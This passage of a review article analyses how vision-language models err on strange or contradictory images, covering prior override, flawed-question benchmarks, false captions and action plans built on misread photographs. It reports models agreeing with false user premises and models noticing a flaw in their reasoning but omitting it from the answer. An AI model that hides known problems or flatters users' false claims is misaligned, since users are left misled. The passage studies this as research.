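Ling sorted a random sample of 200 CAIT errors into four modes. In "statistical frequency bias", the model rejects a scene because it is rare, as with the boy and his parent. In "logical impossibility", it rejects the scene outright, as with the toy mouse. In "alignment failure", it deduces the correct answer but gives the wrong label. In "semantic binding failure", it recognises the objects but assigns them the wrong roles. For example, Gemma 3 12B detected that a knight and a dragon were both holding swords, but identified the knight as the one stabbing when it was the dragon.

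Frequency bias and binding failures are the most common errors among the instruction-tuned models. They are much less common among the reasoning models, where impossibility claims and alignment failures make up more of the errors. Ling sees this as a paradox of overthinking. But part of the shift is automatic, because these are shares of each group's errors. When a model makes fewer errors of one kind, the other kinds make up a larger share even if they are no more frequent.

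The boundaries between the modes are also uncertain. Knights stab dragons in most stories, so the dragon error and the boy error both match the prior. Ling classifies the dragon error as a failure to connect objects with roles and the boy error as a bias, mainly because of the wording of each trace. But the model might have misread the dragon's sword because it expected the knight to attack.

### Misperception or prior override

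Ling's description test gives better evidence about the source of the errors. Each model described the CAIT pictures in words, and three proprietary models, acting as judges, chose between the captions using only the descriptions. When the judges instead read the text used to generate each picture, they were right about 98% of the time, so the questions are easy for anyone who knows what the scene contains. With Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions, the judges averaged 0.762, while Qwen3-VL-8B itself had scored 0.380 on the same questions when given the pictures.

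A rough calculation shows how much the model must have captured. Let $f$ be the share of its descriptions that give the roles correctly. If the judges could only guess on the rest, then

$$0.98f + 0.5(1-f) = 0.762$$

which gives $f \approx 0.55$. If the rest had the roles the wrong way round, the judges would get all of those wrong, so $0.98f = 0.762$ and $f \approx 0.78$. The model therefore described the roles correctly in roughly 55 to 78 scenes out of every 100, but chose the right caption in only 38. In at least 17 to 40 scenes out of 100, it had enough information to describe what was happening and still chose wrongly. (This assumes that the judges had no leaning towards the stranger caption when a description was vague. Any such leaning would lower the estimate, because the stranger caption was always right.)

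A failure of perception does not explain the errors on those scenes well. Ling interprets them as the model's language prior overriding the visual evidence, which fits the below-chance score. But the two conditions also differed in how much the model could write, since it answered the direct question with one letter and described the scene in many words. When a prompt made it describe the scene and then reason, the model itself scored 0.750, so the language prior may have the most influence when a model has to answer at once.

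The remaining 22 to 45 scenes in 100 are harder to explain. The encoder may have missed who was doing what, or the model may have "corrected" the strange scene into an ordinary one while describing it, as Ling suspects models often do. The second would be a prior override at an earlier point. Neither the description nor the judges' answers show which happened. This ambiguity matters more for weaker models. Judges reading descriptions by Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored only about 0.54 and 0.55, so those descriptions mostly failed to convey the roles. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions, the judges scored only 0.835, which suggests that descriptions leave out some of what a model has captured.

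Ling and colleagues make a stronger claim in their follow-up, where one heading reads "Perception Is Not the Bottleneck". They asked three models each question from CDH-Bench, another test of scenes that defy common sense, eight times. They measured how often at least one of $k$ answers was right, and also how often all $k$ matched the prior. If $p$ of the eight answers to a question match the prior, the chance that $k$ answers drawn from them all do so is

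$$\text{prior-lock@}k = \binom{p}{k}\Big/\binom{8}{k}$$

and the researchers average this over all the questions. The floating chair's 87.5% corresponds to seven answers out of eight. Its prior-lock is 7/8 for one answer and zero for eight, because one of the eight was right. Going from one answer to eight raised the chance of at least one right answer by 15 to 22 points and lowered prior-lock by 14 to 18 points. The researchers conclude that the models had access to the right evidence all along.

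That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers. A model picking at random among four options would be right at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time, since $1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$. Going from one try to eight would therefore raise its score by about 65 points, even though it made no use of the image. The trace that mentions the gap between the chair's legs and the rug is stronger evidence than the percentages, but a model could also generate such a detail after arriving at the answer "floating in the air".

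On the same test, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in 45.3% of cases and chose the common-sense option in 37.0%, so about four-fifths of its errors matched the prior. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third would have matched. This confirms that the prior biases the model's answers but, like the high bias rate in VLMBias, doesn't rule out misperception.

A training experiment supports the follow-up's claim better. Ling and colleagues trained only the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, on text alone, and its CAIT score rose from 70.5% to 87.5%. (The starting score is far above 0.380, apparently because the model could reason before answering.) The vision encoder did not change, so it must already have captured enough to answer most of the questions that the model newly got right. The model's scores on ordinary scenes from two other tests changed by no more than 0.3 points,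 which suggests that it had not just learned to prefer strange answers.

The VIA-Bench finding can be reconciled with this. Hou and colleagues read traces from several models and found that most kinds of error began with a misperceived detail, which made a wrong conclusion inevitable. But a misperception appears in a trace only as a false statement about the picture. A model might write "five fingers" because its encoder missed the sixth finger or because its prior suppressed it. The probed model in the VLMBias study, for example, answered "four" even though its internal vectors distinguished five legs from four. The traces are therefore good evidence that faulty logic was not the main problem, but weak evidence that the models lacked the visual information.

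On the present evidence, misperception and override are both common, and which one dominates depends on the picture and the model. A colour-vision plate or a grid of near-identical bears requires fine perception and has no usual answer, so misperception probably explains most of the errors on those. CAIT's scenes have large, recognisable figures and a strong expectation about who does what, which makes override more likely. VIA-Bench's anomalies can cause either failure, because a sixth finger is a small detail and the expectation of five is strong.

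### How many of the errors are logical

Strictly speaking, logical errors are invalid inferences and conclusions that contradict the reasoning before them. *MMErroR* (2026), which tests whether models can identify mistakes in reasoning chains, uses a wider category that also includes missing premises. It separates this category from errors in perception, knowledge and understanding of the question.

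By the strict definition, the rejection of the toy mouse contains an invalid step, and the answer about the girl and the bicycle contradicts the argument for it. The readings of the colour plate and the chair are false premises. In the trace about the boy, the model gives too much weight to a true generalisation, and the loops mostly fail to reach a conclusion. Many of CAIT's errors involve no written reasoning because the models replied with a single letter.

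Hou and colleagues don't count logical errors, so the nearest figures come from tasks with ordinary pictures or abstract puzzles. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that people solve intuitively. Perception errors made up 53% of the failures and reasoning errors 5%, while 41% were wrong inferences about things the picture doesn't show directly, such as past events or quantities hidden behind an obstacle. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), fewer than 4% of the failures examined involved more than one kind of error, which suggests the steps after a misperception are usually sound.

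Reasoning errors also seem to occur later in the chain than perception errors. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify the failures among 8,230 responses to general tasks. Perception failures appeared early, in traces about as long as the correct ones, while reasoning failures appeared late, in much longer traces. The loops in VIA-Bench don't fit this pattern, because uncertainty about the picture made those traces long. A long trace about a contradictory picture is therefore poor evidence of a logical error.

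The share of reasoning errors also depends on how accurately a model perceives the image. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separated perception from reasoning in abstract visual puzzles. On one set of puzzles, 68.8% of the errors were perceptual when an older model, LLaVA-1.5, handled perception. When GPT-4o handled it instead, all the remaining errors were in reasoning.

Strictly logical errors are probably a small minority of the errors on contradictory pictures, perhaps about one in twenty, as on intuitive tasks. The share could be higher for reasoning models, whose errors on CAIT include more outright rejections and more final answers that contradict a correct deduction.

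## Noticing the contradiction instead of answering as if it were not there

A model can perceive a picture and reason correctly yet still give an unreliable answer because the question contains a contradiction. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) includes instructions for turning sound questions into contradictory ones. In one example, the original task is to find the area of a rectangular garden 12 metres long and 8 metres wide, and the added false premise is that the garden is 14 metres long. A false premise can conflict with the text or with the picture. For example, the text might give the length as 12 metres while a label on the drawing gives 14.

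A model that answers anyway might write "96 square metres", from 12 × 8, or "112 square metres", from 14 × 8. One that abstains might write only that it can't answer. One that names the conflict points out that the text and the drawing give different lengths. One that asks for clarification might write, "Is the garden 12 or 14 metres long?"

Answering anyway is risky because "96 square metres" looks the same whether the model missed the 14 or detected it and chose the 12 without saying so. Abstaining avoids a wrong number, but the user doesn't learn what to fix. A clarifying question works well if the user knows the length, but not in an automated system where nobody can reply. A model can also combine these responses, for example by naming the conflict and giving both areas.

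### Hits and false alarms

A warning about a question that really is flawed is a hit, and a warning about a sound one is a false alarm. The two rates are

$$H = \frac{\text{flawed questions flagged}}{\text{all flawed questions}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{sound questions flagged}}{\text{all sound questions}}$$

Suppose a test has 100 flawed questions and 100 sound ones. Model A objects to all 200, while model B objects to 60 of the flawed questions and 5 of the sound ones. On the flawed questions alone, A scores 100% and B scores 60%. Adding the sound questions reverses the ranking when the score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, $H - F$. Both rates are 100% for A, so its score is zero, the same as for a model that tosses a coin. A's objections carry no information because it objects whatever the picture shows. B's score is 55 points.

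Models produce false alarms. For example, several reported illusions in Ullman's ordinary drawings. Yet many tests of whether models detect contradictions contain only flawed inputs.

### Questions about things that don't exist

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) pairs 300 pictures with five questions each. Some pictures show hybrids of animals and objects, such as a robotic horse, about which one question asks "What does this mechanical horse consume to keep its machinery operational?" Others show impossible situations, such as soup in a shoe, or invented figures from fiction and myth. The researchers consider all 1,500 questions unanswerable.

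The prompt told the models to reply "5" if they thought the question had no certain answer, and it listed sample phrases such as "It is impossible to answer." One version of the test also included four answer options, all wrong. The table shows how often each model abstained, in per cent, first with the options and then without them.

| Model | Hybrids | Impossible situations | Invented figures |
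|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 / 93.0 | 48.4 / 68.8 | 57.1 / 89.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 / 81.4 | 25.8 / 50.1 | 14.4 / 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.0 / 69.6 | 29.2 / 46.6 | 15.2 / 61.0 |
| LLaVA 7B | 3 / 97.2 | 4 / 98.0 | 0 / 95.4 |

GPT-4.1 answered about 86% of the questions about invented figures when it was given answer options, but only about 21% without them. A list of options normally implies that one of them is right, so the format may push a model towards answering questions it would otherwise decline. Saadat and colleagues noticed in early trials that models often described a question as unanswerable in their explanation (one reads, "The premise of the question is nonsensical") and then chose an answer anyway.

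LLaVA has the highest abstention rates without options, but a control shows that they mean very little. The researchers gave the models 1,000 answerable questions about ordinary photographs, and LLaVA abstained on 97.2% of those, compared with 96.7% of the unanswerable ones. LLaVA therefore behaves almost exactly like model A in the example above. Gemini abstained on about 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the ordinary ones, so it did distinguish between them. That difference may partly reflect how strange the pictures in the unanswerable set looked, because the control used real photographs rather than strange pictures with answerable questions.

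### Flaws that the question does not mention

VisionTrap's prompt reminds models that they may abstain. Most users give no such reminder, often because they don't know that anything is wrong. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with instructions that look normal but conflict with the picture. In one, the user asks for the brand of a lipstick on a shopping page where the title gives one brand and the product details another. Other instructions refer to a missing object, to "the computer" when there are several, or to a task that is impossible in the scene. The paper's text reports 643 cases, though its category counts add up to 654.

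A model judge decided whether each response showed awareness of the flaw. The table gives the results for the two strongest of the six models under different prompts.

| Prompt | o3 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 31.49 | 35.37 |
| Think step by step: final answer | 13.45 | 17.74 |
| Think step by step: written reasoning | 27.98 | 40.89 |
| Be cautious and point out potential issues | 46.32 | 50.60 |
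| May ask a question instead of answering | 32.75 | 58.19 |
| Must ask a question | 94.62 | 96.32 |
| Yes-or-no question about the flaw | 83.48 | 65.08 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that strong models can detect these flaws but often suppress that ability to comply with the user. Their argument relies on changing only the prompt while keeping the picture and the model the same. If o3's encoder had failed to capture the missing object or the second brand, a different instruction couldn't have restored that information. The step-by-step results also support the conclusion. On factual contradictions such as the lipstick page, o3's written reasoning mentioned the problem in 40.8% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 5.88%.

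Chain-of-thought prompting roughly halved the scores for final answers, but the drop overstates the harm. The prompt told the models to write their reasoning separately from their answer. GPT-4o mentioned the flaw slightly more often in its reasoning than it had in its ordinary responses, and o3 slightly less often. The models therefore detected about as many flaws as before but more often left them out of the answer, which still matters when the user sees only the answer.

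The yes-or-no results are weaker evidence than they look. Every case is flawed, so the right answer within a category is apparently always the same, and a model can score well by favouring it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96.47% when asked whether the object was present (right answer "no") and 3.30% when asked whether the page contained a contradiction (right answer "yes"), so it seems to have answered "no" to nearly everything. o3 scored at least 75% in all four categories, which a simple preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain. On factual contradictions, GPT-4o scored 28.67% when asked outright, a little below the 32.35% it scored without any hint, so there is little sign that it has a hidden ability to detect them.

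The scores above 94% need the same caution, because a model required to output a question will also output one when the instruction is sound. The scores show that when something is wrong, the questions from o3 and GPT-4o usually identify it, but they don't show that either model can detect when a question is needed. When questions were optional, o3 produced one in only 13.76% of cases, although 98.88% of those questions addressed the real flaw.

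### Contradictions in shop listings

If the main problem is that models don't point out contradictions unprompted, they should do well when a question directs them to one. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nearly 15,000 such questions about online shop listings and similar material, into which the researchers had inserted contradictions. Perception questions require a single skill, such as reading a brand name. Integration questions combine two or three skills, often to compare the picture with the text. Reasoning questions require several clues and some general knowledge, as when a luxury logo appears beside a suspiciously low price. The table shows the average of the task scores at each level, in per cent.

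| Level | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 92.8 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 69.6 |
| Integration | 94.7 | 85.2 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| Reasoning | 88.5 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 67.4 |

Tian and colleagues report a consistent decline from perception to reasoning, but these averages rise at the middle level before they fall. People find the reasoning questions harder as well. Gemini trails them by between 15 and 16 points at every level, so its lower reasoning score may just reflect harder questions. GPT-4.1 does fall further behind on reasoning, by 18.7 points compared with 9.5 on integration. (The people's overall average comes to about 92%, not the 95.2% that the paper gives.)

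Writing out their reasoning raised models' average accuracy on questions that require rule-based logic only slightly, from 49.1% to 50.8%. A method that alternates reasoning with marking regions of the picture reached 53.5%. Models miss contradictions even when the question points towards them, so their failure to look for contradictions unprompted is only part of the problem.

### Volunteering a criticism

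*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 3,146 flawed questions from subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and medicine. The flaws were of four types: unclear wording, contradictory premises, missing information and questions that no evidence could settle. The prompts gave no hint of the flaws, and a model had to point out the problem explicitly, so silently correcting it counted as a miss.

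On average, the 14 models flagged 33.2% of the flawed questions. The table shows the hit rates for all flaws and for three kinds of contradiction, followed by the false-alarm rate on 639 sound questions.

| Model | All flaws (%) | Text against picture (%) | Picture against picture (%) | Text against text (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.0 | 66.9 | 34.7 | 83.1 | 18.8 |
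| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.2 | 21.8 | 3.1 | 41.0 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.4 | 70.1 | 20.8 | 49.5 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.7 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 17.9 | n/a |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.8 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 0.94 |
| Mean of 14 models | 33.2 | 30.7 | 12.4 | 39.0 | n/a |

Contradictions between two pictures were the hardest of the three types for every model in the table, which is consistent with the poor results on pairs of photographs of one room. GPT-5.1 almost never mentioned these contradictions.

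Li and colleagues rank the models by a score that multiplies the hit rate by the quality of the criticism. Judges rate both the diagnosis and the suggested remedy from 0 to 2. Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 1.47 and 1.69, so its score is

$$60.0\times\frac{1.47/2 + 1.69/2}{2} = 47.4$$

which puts it well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 35.4. The score doesn't include false alarms, and Qwen3-VL-235B makes about twelve times as many as Claude. On the questions used for the false-alarm test, $H - F$ is 40.0 points for Qwen (58.8 − 18.8) and 38.0 for Claude (39.6 − 1.56), so most of the lead disappears.

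False alarms matter more when flawed questions are rare. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 questions are flawed. At those rates, Qwen would flag about 12 of the flawed questions and 184 of the sound ones, so only 6% of its warnings would be justified. Claude would flag about 8 flawed questions and 15 sound ones, so about 34% would be justified. Claude's warnings would be much more useful where nearly every question is sound, even though it misses more of the flaws.

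MMPCBench also supports the idea that models notice more flaws than they report. Li and colleagues scored the reasoning and the final response separately for five models with readable reasoning. The reasoning identified the flaw in 47% of cases and the response in 28%. GLM-4.6V and ByteDance's Doubao left more than 60% of the flaws they had identified out of their responses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28%. The models varied much less in how often they noticed a flaw than in how often they reported it.

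*Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found something similar when questions included false details about ordinary photographs, such as calling a light-coloured dog black. GPT-4o spotted these traps in 11.26% of cases on one set of photographs and 4.22% on another. Ovis2-16B, an open model, had the highest rates, at 22.62% and 20.41%. Most of GPT-4o's responses, 66.42% and 58.63%, were classed as recognising the trap but going along with it. The researchers attribute many wrong answers to models trusting the user's prompt too much. Survey participants identified more of the traps than GPT-4o did, though they often left parts of the questions unanswered.

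### Diagrams that contradict the problem

In mathematics, a mismatch between a diagram and the text isn't always a contradiction. Textbook diagrams are often not to scale, so a garden drawn twice as long as it is wide is compatible with text that gives its sides as 12 and 8 metres. But if the diagram labels the longer side 14 metres, it does contradict the text.

Other information in the problem can sometimes settle which number is right. Suppose the text adds that 40 metres of fence enclose the garden. With a width of 8 metres, the two candidate lengths require

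$$2(12+8) = 40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(14+8) = 44$$

metres of fence. The fence supports the 12, so a good response gives the area as 96 square metres and mentions that the label is probably wrong. If the fence were 44 metres long, it would support the label and an area of 112. With 42 metres of fence, the length would have to be 13 metres, which matches neither number. The model should then report the conflict and ask for the correct measurements. Finding this out means using the length of the fence, which a solver who simply multiplies the two sides never needs.

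*ChitraMiti* (2026), a Bengali geometry test, instead leaves the diagram correct and changes one spatial relation in the written description. The original answer is still right, so a model can find it by checking the description against the diagram. On a set of 200 problems, the change lowered the accuracy of all five models, from a range of 16.2% to 34.0% down to a range of 11.5% to 22.5%. Every model already got about two-thirds or more of the problems wrong with the correct description, and the change lowered accuracy by only 2.2 to 12 percentage points, although the paper concludes that the altered text misled even the strongest model on most problems.

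*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) describes models that draw diagrams to help solve a problem but get the lengths, slopes or axis scales wrong. A solver that treats such a diagram as correct may calculate the wrong area under a curve or wrongly conclude that two triangles are similar. The paper suggests checking right angles and axes before using the diagram, and solving the problem from the text alone if the diagram seems unreliable.

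*PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in research papers, including figures that contradict the text, and turns them into multiple-choice questions. These inconsistencies are more realistic than planted errors, but each question asks what the inconsistency is, so a model doesn't have to notice that there is one.

### When the user wants an answer anyway

One objection to all these tests is that users often want a playful or literal answer. If a child asks what the robotic horse eats, "oil and electricity" is a much better reply than "It is impossible to answer", but VisionTrap would count it as a failure. Another question in the test is how Zeus generates electricity. In Greek myth the Cyclopes make his thunderbolts, and a user may well be satisfied with that answer. For questions like these, a low abstention rate may only show that a model went along with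 the fiction.

The objection has much less force for the garden or the lipstick, where the user probably wants a fact about the real world. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would want to know about the conflict, $L$ the cost of not mentioning it and $c$ the cost of a needless warning. Mentioning it is worthwhile when $pL > (1-p)c$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

If someone is about to order turf for the garden and a missed conflict would do 20 times as much harm as a needless warning, the model should warn them whenever $p$ is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a needless warning would spoil a joke and a missed conflict would do only a quarter as much harm, the model should warn only when $p$ is above 80%.

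A model can also answer while giving the warning, so that the warning causes the user little trouble: "96 square metres, using the 12 metres in the text, though the drawing has 14." MMPCBench gives full marks for a correct answer that makes its assumption explicit. Qwen3-VL-235B corrected the problem in this way for 37% of the flawed questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often asked for clarification, in 23% of cases. VisionTrap does not allow such a response, because the model must give a single number.

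A warning about an impossible image should not deny what the image shows, as one model did when it rejected the toy mouse's attack on the cat as physically impossible. An answer of "five" for the five-legged dog may also need to mention that this is unusual, depending on why the user is asking.

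## Misleading text beside the picture, and plans of action based on it

A caption such as "a dog on its four legs" under the picture of the five-legged dog gives the same wrong number that the model's prior favors. If the model doesn't detect the conflict between caption and picture, the caption can make the wrong answer more likely.

In the odds calculation, the caption adds another factor. Suppose the prior again favours four legs by 1,000 to 1, and the model gives the picture enough weight to favour five by 10,000 to 1. Without a caption, five is ahead by 10 to 1. If the model also treats the caption as 100 times likelier to accompany a four-legged dog than a five-legged one, the odds become

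$$\frac{P(\text{four}\mid\text{image, caption})}{P(\text{five}\mid\text{image, caption})} = \frac{1000}{1}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{100}{1} = \frac{10}{1}$$

and the model now gives the wrong answer.

A factor of 100 is reasonable if the person who wrote the caption counted the legs. But people can write "four legs" about a dog without counting, and someone who did so would write the same caption for either dog. The factor should then be 1, so the caption shouldn't change the odds. A model that gives such a caption more weight is in effect counting one expectation twice, once from its training data and once from the caption.

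*When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026) distinguishes text that merely contradicts a picture from text that supports a particular wrong answer. A caption that falsely describes what one would expect to see is of the second kind. Such text can mislead a model even when the picture is ordinary. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) started with 920 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs that all 11 of their models answered correctly. After one message arguing for a wrong answer, average accuracy fell to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the messages, still scored 84.6%, while GPT-4o-mini fell to 16.3%. The messages were written to persuade, so a plain caption would probably mislead models less often.

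### False captions on strange pictures

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) uses the term contextual sycophancy for cases in which a caption or other outside text overrides what the picture shows. Lai and Huang tested for it with 499 strange scenes from the WHOOPS! collection and 499 ordinary photographs. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a true sentence, a false one and an irrelevant one. For the strange scenes, the false sentence described what one would normally expect.

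The strange scenes fall into five overlapping families. Lai and Huang did not label every picture, so there are no separate scores for each family.

| Family | Subject of the question | What the picture shows | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object substitution | Food in a microwave | Ice cream | Leftovers |
| Attribute mismatch | Top light of a traffic signal | Green | Red |
| Relation or action mismatch | Animals at a watering hole | Fighting | Drinking |
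| Function mismatch | Utensil for soup | Fork | Spoon |
| Scene mismatch | Natural light display | Aurora over the Eiffel Tower | Aurora over an Arctic landscape |

The false text came in three strengths. The weak version was hedged ("The scene resembles a woman holding balloons"), and the medium version stated the claim briefly ("A woman is holding a bunch of balloons"). The strong version added detail and was usually worded as a description of the image. The table shows percentage accuracy on the strange scenes, as marked by a model judge.

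| Model | No text | Weak false text | Medium false text | Strong false text | True text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2 | 73.9 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 60.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 39.3 | 44.6 | 52.3 | 29.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 38.3 |

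GPT-5.1 behaved as the theory of a strengthened prior predicts, at least with the strong text. It adopted the false claim in 92.0% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 26.3% to 7.9%. The other five models did better with strong false text than with no text, and better with false text than with true text, by 11 to 23 points. It seems unlikely that models perceive a picture more accurately with a false caption than with a correct one.

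The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. Many include the word "usually" or "typically". "Leftovers" is a sensible answer to a question about what people usually heat in a microwave, but Lai and Huang count it as wrong. When Lietzow and colleagues asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they counted the learned answer as right. The scores therefore depend partly on whether a model interprets the question as being about this picture or about the world.

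The prompts also differed in that only those with text told the model to prioritise the visual evidence if the text and the picture conflicted. Only false text conflicts with the picture and triggers this instruction, which may be why it produced better scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 8.6% to 52.3% is more likely due to this instruction than to any benefit of being misled.

GPT-5.1's drop in accuracy is harder to dismiss because it happened despite the instruction, but it depends on who wrote the text. When GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. Strong false text also lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 64.0% to 39.1%, so the text can mislead it even when the prior doesn't support the text.

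Lai and Huang also varied when the models saw the text. In one version, GPT-5.1 described the picture without access to the text, and a second call then produced an answer from the description and the text. This raised its accuracy with strong false text to 84.2%, compared with 63.7% when the text was visible during the description. For the other five models, withholding the text at first changed accuracy by between −5 and +8 points.

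The difference of about 20 points for GPT-5.1 suggests that the text influenced what it reported seeing as well as its choice of answer. But the two description prompts weren't identical, since the one with text included an invitation to use it to help identify objects. Both also ended with an instruction to answer about this particular image, not about what is typical. That removes the ambiguity in "usually" and probably accounts for part of the rise from 7.9%.

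### A check with neutral questions

In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models strange pictures with neutral questions about what was in them, then added a misleading statement that supported the expected answer. On open questions, all 12 models did worse with the statement, and their average accuracy fell from 67.4% to 58.3%. On multiple-choice questions, ten of the 12 did worse, but the average fell only from 74.4% to 70.2%.

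GPT-5.1's scores hardly changed in this test, falling from 77.48% to 77.15% on multiple choice and from 68.54% to 65.56% on open questions. Its collapse in Lai and Huang's test is therefore not a general response to false text. ByteDance's Seed 1.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both lost more than 11 points in each format. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher on multiple choice with the misleading statement (95.36%) than without it (92.05%).

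The test also included ordinary pictures with false statements, where the text contradicts both the picture and the prior. If the text and the prior amplified each other, false text should lower scores much more on the strange pictures. On multiple choice, the models averaged 73.3% on the ordinary pictures and 70.2% on the strange ones; on open questions, the averages were 57.4% and 58.3%. The comparison is rough because the two sets use different questions, but it gives little sign of amplification. A false caption seems to act as additional evidence for the wrong answer.

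### Photographs whose appearance is misleading

The pictures in these tests show strange scenes accurately. A photograph of a normal scene can also mislead, for example when a distant object lines up with a near one and seems to touch it. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, call this a situational illusion. For their test, MSIBench, they collected 904 real photographs whose appearance hides the true state of the scene, mostly from websites such as Reddit and Zhihu.

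Each photograph has a true-or-false question and an open question. Models received both questions with and without a description of the misleading appearance. In another 107 tasks, the model had to write a plan of action in two to six numbered steps. The researchers tested 20 models, some with more than one setting, for a total of 27 configurations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without the misleading description and then with it.

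| Model | True or false | Open question | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.87 / 81.53 | 83.96 / 86.95 | 63.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.70 / 66.81 | 68.36 / 70.80 | 39.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.99 / 50.66 | 49.78 / 51.22 | 43.93 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.26 / 61.50 | 50.11 / 54.09 | 20.56 |
| Mean of closed models | 63.72 / 61.55 | 61.13 / 62.05 | 44.67 |
| Mean of open models | 56.18 / 52.71 | 50.12 / 46.60 | 29.14 |

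Averaged over both versions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 81% on the true-or-false questions and 85% on the open ones. The closed models averaged about 63% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would score 50%, and GPT-5.5 was barely above chance.

The misleading description lowered true-or-false accuracy in 22 of the 27 configurations, usually by a few points. On open questions it raised accuracy in 13, including most of the closed-model configurations. Even a wrong description of how the scene looks may direct a capable model to the part of the picture that needs checking. That would fit GPT-5.1's better scores with weak and medium false text. Lai and Huang suggest that such text may have pointed the model to the relevant subject without imposing an answer.

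Performance also varied with the cause of the illusion. Photographs taken from unusual angles, where it is hard to tell which way is down, were the hardest on average, and those with unclear boundaries between objects were the easiest. On planning, the gap between the easiest and hardest causes was almost 32 points, but only 107 tasks were divided among five causes, so some of the groups must be small.

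### From a misread mug to spilled milk

One photograph shows a mug filled with milk. The surface of the milk looks like the bottom of a mug, so the mug seems to be upside down. The user asks for a plan to put a straw in it.

A model that misreads the picture concludes that the opening faces the table. A straw has to go in through the opening, so the first step in its plan is to turn the mug over. That would be correct if the mug were upside down, but it is upright and full, so a robot that carried out the plan would pour the milk onto the table. As with the misread colour-vision plate, the model reasons soundly from a false premise.

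If a model is only answering a question about the mug, its mistake does no damage until someone relies on the answer. A plan turns the same mistake into a physical action, which may be hard to undo, so even a fairly confident reading is worth checking. As with warnings about a conflict, the threshold depends on how much worse the error would be than the extra check. If spilling the milk would be 50 times as bad as taking a second look from the side, it is worth looking again whenever the chance that the mug is full is above 1 in 50, or 2%. A model that is 95% sure the mug is upside down should still check before turning it over.

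Closed models scored about 17 points lower on planning than on open questions, and open models about 19 points lower. Part of the gap is expected, because a model can read a scene correctly and still make a bad plan. If the 107 planning photographs were as hard to read as the rest, and no model made a good plan from a misreading, closed models would have planned well for about 73% of the scenes they read correctly (44.67 divided by 61.59). Neither assumption is certain, particularly since the researchers chose the planning photographs separately.

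The planning scores are also imprecise because there were so few tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 68 correct plans out of 107 (63.55%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 73%. No robot carried out the plans, and each model worked from a single photograph. A real robot could look again as it approached the mug, so the scores don't show how often one would spill the milk. Yang and colleagues also didn't add misleading descriptions to the planning tasks, so their results don't show whether a false caption would make the plans worse.

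### Where the errors in MSIBench arise

Yang and colleagues classified the errors of one model, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode on. They attributed 45.79% of these errors to observation, 33.68% to grounding and 20.53% to reasoning. These percentages match 87, 64 and 39 errors out of 190. The model made many more than 190 errors over the whole test, so the classified errors may be a sample.

In an observation failure, the model misses or misreads the evidence. In one photograph, it overlooked a cat in the background and mistook that cat's ear for the fur of the cat in front. In a grounding failure, the model detects the relevant details but connects them incorrectly, often because of prior knowledge. For example, it interpreted a shadow on a hippo as black straps, apparently because of a prior assumption that a hippo in a zoo might wear a harness. In many of these errors, prior knowledge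 probably overrides the visual evidence.

Most of the reasoning failures are not errors of logic. In the researchers' example, the photograph is rotated by 90 degrees and the model mistakes a wall for the floor under people's feet. Other studies might well classify this mistake about the scene's spatial layout as misperception, so the share of strictly logical errors could be much smaller than 20.53%.

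### Two limits on the MSIBench results

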